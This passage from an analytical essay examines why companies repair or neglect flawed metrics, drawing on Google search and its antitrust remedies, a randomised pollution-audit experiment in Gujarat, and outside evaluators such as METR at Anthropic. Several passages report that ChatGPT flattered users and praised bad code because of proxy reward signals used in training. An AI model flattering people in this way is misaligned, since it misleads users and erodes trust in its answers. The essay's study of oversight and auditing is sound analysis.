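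Five cases can't settle the matter, especially as they differ in other ways. OpenAI could remove HH by restoring an older model, but producing a less flattering model with the same skills took more work. Journalists are also more likely to write about a harmful fault that lasted for a year than about one that a company fixed quickly and quietly. Repairs can be slow without any commercial reason, as Google's long struggle to speed up its results page shows.

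### What is different for AI developers

OpenAI earns money from subscriptions, business customers and software developers as well as advertising. When a subscriber on a fixed monthly fee talks for another hour, OpenAI earns nothing extra and spends more on computing. This should weaken its incentive to prolong conversations, in line with Hagiu and Jullien's finding about access fees. But subscribers have to renew, and someone who has grown attached to a chatbot is more likely to renew. A company that buys a model to write software has better reasons to leave if the model praises bad code.

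OpenAI also has stronger rivals than Google had in search, which by the selection rule should lead to more repairs, but only where people notice and want the improvement. The Code Orange was a response to competition, and the complaint behind it was that a safer model didn't appeal to people enough. Competition will probably push a developer to fix wrong answers about train times, but it may also push the developer toward more flattery.

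Perhaps the biggest difference is that Facebook could set the weight of the angry reaction to zero and leave the rest of its formula alone. OpenAI's engineers can't turn down a single number for flattery after training, because the reward signals have already shaped the model. An instruction in the system prompt can help, as it did on that Sunday night, but a lasting repair requires retraining the model with different rewards. Those rewards are also proxies, and the new model may have faults that the old one didn't. If OpenAI restores an older model instead, it also loses whatever else the update taught the new one, which is why GG stayed in use.

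Retraining also changes something people may have grown fond of. Some ChatGPT users missed the older model like a friend when GPT-5 replaced it, whereas few searchers would miss a content farm. Altman gave in to these users in mid-October, announcing that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

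## What makes a company repair a metric against its own interest?

A company that cares only about revenue will leave a fault in its search engine if fixing it would lose more advertising revenue than satisfied users would bring in. A company might still make the repair because its engineers never see the lost revenue, because it plans far enough ahead, or because it has strong rivals. Otherwise, outsiders may have to measure its results, or a court or regulator may have to force the repair.

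### Hiding revenue from the people who make repairs

Google reportedly keeps revenue figures from its ranking engineers, which removes the most direct commercial pressure on their repairs to the metric. But even with search and ads separated, the two teams could share growth targets, and executives could move staff from research to growth projects.

Credit rating agencies provide some evidence that separating judgements from commercial interests makes them more accurate. Griffin and Tang studied an agency where two teams judged the same kind of complex debt security. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented ratings team, and the difference between them predicted which ratings the agency would later lower. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites this as a sign of how commercial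 interests bias ratings.

The comparison is useful because both teams worked for the same company, but it covers only one agency. It also suggests that an accurate team isn't enough, since the agency issued ratings that it later had to lower. Google had a similar problem with page speed, because the person who assessed it couldn't stop a launch. A protected team needs some power over launches and a budget that executives can't move to growth projects when revenue is weak.

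### Waiting for the long-run result

Long-run measures remove the pressure to accept a quick gain that later turns into a loss. The evidence for this is fairly good, since Google halved the number of ads it showed on phones after its experiments on ads blindness, even though showing more would have earned more at first.

Somebody has to tolerate the loss until the gain exceeds it. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that putting official websites first immediately costs 0.15% of revenue, and that the gain from satisfied users builds toward 0.23% to 0.34% with a half-life of six months. Monthly revenue would take five to nine months to return to its old level, and the company would need roughly 11 to 23 months to earn back the lost revenue. An executive with quarterly targets would miss several of them, even though the repair eventually makes money.

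Long-run measures also leave out harm that doesn't drive people away, such as search results that omit a page they never knew about or a chatbot's flattery.

### Competition and the remedies in United States v. Google

The remedies in United States v. Google are meant to restore the pressure that strong rivals put on a company to repair its search results.

Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, found that the search access points covered by Google's contracts accounted for about half of all US search queries. Rivals that couldn't reach these users also couldn't collect the data they needed to improve, and the contracts reduced the incentive to invest in search. The judge's main orders were:

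- Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute Search, its Chrome browser, its voice assistant or its Gemini chatbot. It can still pay to be the default, but it can't make the payments conditional on keeping its products in place for more than a year.
- Google must give qualified competitors some of the data in its search index and some records of how people use its results. It doesn't have to share advertising data.
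- Google must supply these competitors with search results and text advertisements, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they develop their own technology.
- Google must publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions, so that it can't raise prices by secretly adjusting them.

The data and advertisements matter as well as the contracts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that being the default on a phone brings in a billion queries a year, and that Google earns $60 per thousand queries while a rival earns $40. The default is then worth $60 million a year to Google and $40 million to the rival, so Google can outbid the rival every year, even without an exclusive contract. A rival with better results and advertisements could earn more per query and afford a higher bid.

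The orders last six years. A technical committee will help the plaintiffs and the court enforce them, but it has no mandate to judge how well Google ranks pages. In December 2025 the court settled the details, including who counts as a qualified competitor. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), a company must protect the data, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete with Google. Chatbot developers such as OpenAI can qualify.

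The plaintiffs wanted to audit a competitor only if they suspected it of abusing the data. Google wanted every competitor to prove each year that it still qualified. The court agreed with Google because an audit would probably come after the damage was done. It requires a regular check on the companies that receive Google's data, but no similar check on the quality of Google's results.

Mehta refused several stronger measures. He did not order Google to sell Chrome, which he said it had not used to break the law. He did not require it to show people a screen for choosing a search engine, because he thought judges should avoid dictating product design and saw little evidence that such screens increase competition. He also rejected a ban on Google favouring its own services, saying the ban had "no legal or factual basis". None of his orders requires Google to keep its IS score above a certain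 level or to put the most useful page first.

Of the remedies Mehta refused, a ban on Google's payments is the most disputed. He feared that a ban would hurt consumers as well as the phone makers and browser developers that depend on the money. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, replies that companies like Apple, which received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, would manage without the payments. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. The objection is reasonable for Apple, but less so for a small browser developer that gets most of its income from Google.

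It is hard to say how much Google's ranking would improve if the remedies worked. Allcott and colleagues found that a third of the people paid to try Bing kept using it, so easier access to users should help rivals. But reversing Bing's results had no clear effect on whether people stayed, which suggests competition puts little pressure on a search engine to fix faults that users barely notice.

Chatbots may put more pressure on Google than the court's orders do. An Apple executive testified that Google queries in Apple's browser had recently fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Mehta noted that US queries had grown by 1.5% to 2% since Google introduced AI Overviews, and thought the feature might have strengthened Google's position.

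Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the enforcers want the court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision to allow payments. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' argument that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google wants the court to reverse the finding, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

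The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the appeals court to prioritize the case and hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, Law360 reported. They still disagree about what the existing orders require. Google has told the trial court that the enforcers' demands go beyond the court's decision, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

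Outside measurement makes it harder for a company to overstate its performance. But outsiders may be no more honest than the company if it chooses and pays them. Duflo and colleagues tested a solution in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

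These rules didn't work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the measurements. An auditor who reported a violation also risked losing the customer.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

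1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants couldn't look for a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they weren't competing for the same customers.
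4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Even if each visit has only a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who invents the results of ten visits has about an 89% chance of having at least one of them re-checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

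### What the new system changed

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the researchers found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, when only 19% were in that range. The auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

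Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, since auditors still placed too many plants just below the limit.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a plant was within the limit when working under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors, which is encouraging for anyone worried about the regress of correctors.

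About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

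Honest reports reduced pollution mainly at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. These plants were also the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

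Duflo and colleagues introduced the new system as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests they helped, but the researchers didn't assign the bonuses to a random subset of auditors. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

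The new system seems to have been worth the expense. The researchers tentatively estimated that it cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, though they had to make strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### Could a company use this to check itself?

A company could copy parts of the design. Its board could choose an outside firm to rate search results, pay it from a fixed budget and hire a second firm to re-check a random sample. Re-checking 20% of one of Google's standing sets of 15,000 queries would mean rating the results for 3,000 queries again. Re-checking might catch mistakes like the one Google made when it compared itself with Bing without giving Bing the user's location.

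However, the Gujarat experiment depended on a regulator that wasn't a polluter. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the regulator approved the changes and took part in the study. If the plants had run the central pool, they could have ended the experiment as soon as they disliked the results. A company that checks itself can end the check at any time, and its board may care as much about growth as its executives do.

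The plants also had to meet legal limits on specific pollutants. No law sets a minimum for how useful search results must be, so even an accurate rating wouldn't show that Google had broken a rule. An auditor would instead need to compare Google's results with its rivals' or with its own earlier ones.

Google's raters have no obvious reason to flatter the search team, so false measurements may not be the company's main problem. Even with an accurate IS score, executives could move engineers to other projects. An auditor would therefore have to check which repairs Google had considered and abandoned, as well as the quality of its results.

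### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI developers have recently begun giving outsiders much better access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, promised to let an outside team work inside the company. The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Assessing training methods could matter for faults like ChatGPT's flattery, which came from the reward signals used in training.

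Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to remove some sensitive findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic provides the six evaluators with equipment and workspace. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

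Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets.

Plants in the Gujarat system couldn't choose their auditor, whereas Anthropic decides whom to let in. The plants also had no right to remove findings from their audits, which the auditors had to send to the regulator. AI companies have a better excuse for redactions, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help criminals. But a company that decides which findings are sensitive can also remove findings that are only embarrassing.

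No central fund pays the evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. METR is in a stronger position because it is a nonprofit that has historically relied on donations, though it still needs Anthropic's permission to evaluate the company.

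In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, largely because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. Gyges is right that METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything, but Anthropic would have to explain why if it expelled its evaluators, so the arrangement still puts some pressure on the company.

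In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an early case of outside access, in which METR was allowed to read a private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

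Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, but METR gave readers a better idea of how close the figure was. Brinsa complains that the public received METR's conclusion without most of the evidence for it. METR had fewer difficulties earlier in the year, when it assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, with exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement partly makes up for redactions, because readers learn whether they are missing something important even if they can't learn what it is.

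The evaluators' work would also benefit from being checked. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A second evaluator who can repeat a test can find out whether the first was too lenient.

### Orders and penalties

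A legal order can make a company carry out a repair it would otherwise reject, if the penalty for refusing is large enough. At Google's 2020 revenue, putting official websites first would cost $53 million to $87 million a year. If a regulator had a one-in-five chance each year of catching Google not doing this, the fine would have to be at least $265 million to $435 million for the repair to be cheaper. The European Commission imposed a fine of this size, €460 million, in July 2026.

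It is hard to write an enforceable order to repair a ranking metric. Judge Mehta rejected a general rule against getting round the remedies because it was too vague to enforce, and an order to "rank the most useful page first" would be even vaguer. Regulators therefore tend to forbid specific conduct, such as favouring a company's own shopping results. A company can comply with such a rule and still make its results worse, as Google says has happened in Europe.

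Legal pressure can also discourage good repairs. Google stopped applying manual penalties under its site reputation rule in Europe while under investigation, although the rule targeted a real way of gaming its ranking.

The order to disclose changes to the ad auctions suggests a more modest approach. Publishing every change to the ranking formula would help spammers, but Google could publish its average IS score and the score's yearly change without revealing the formula. An outside firm could re-check a sample of the ratings. This wouldn't force Google to make any particular repair, but advertisers, journalists and rivals could see whether quality was falling.

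### How the safeguards depend on each other

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their design depended on each other. Auditors might have taken higher pay without doing more work if nobody re-checked their readings. Re-checks alone would have been weak if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win customers. The safeguards for search engines and AI developers have similar gaps.

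| Safeguard | Pressure it removes | Pressure it leaves | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding revenue from engineers | To reject repairs because of their cost | Managers can set growth targets and move staff | A protected budget and power over launches |
| Long-run measures | To accept quick gains that later become losses | Some harms never reduce revenue | Ratings by people outside the company |
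| Competition | To neglect quality when users can't easily leave | Users may not notice faults, or may like them | Published comparisons of quality |
| Outside measurement | To exaggerate one's own performance | The company can ignore the findings or end access | A regulator that chooses the evaluators and can impose penalties |
| Legal orders | To refuse repairs that lose money | Companies can follow the wording and miss the purpose | Measuring the results of compliance |

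The evidence is strongest for outside measurement combined with penalties, because Duflo and colleagues tested it in a randomised experiment and measured pollution as well as the honesty of the reports. Even in that experiment, plants that had little to fear from the regulator didn't noticeably reduce their pollution.
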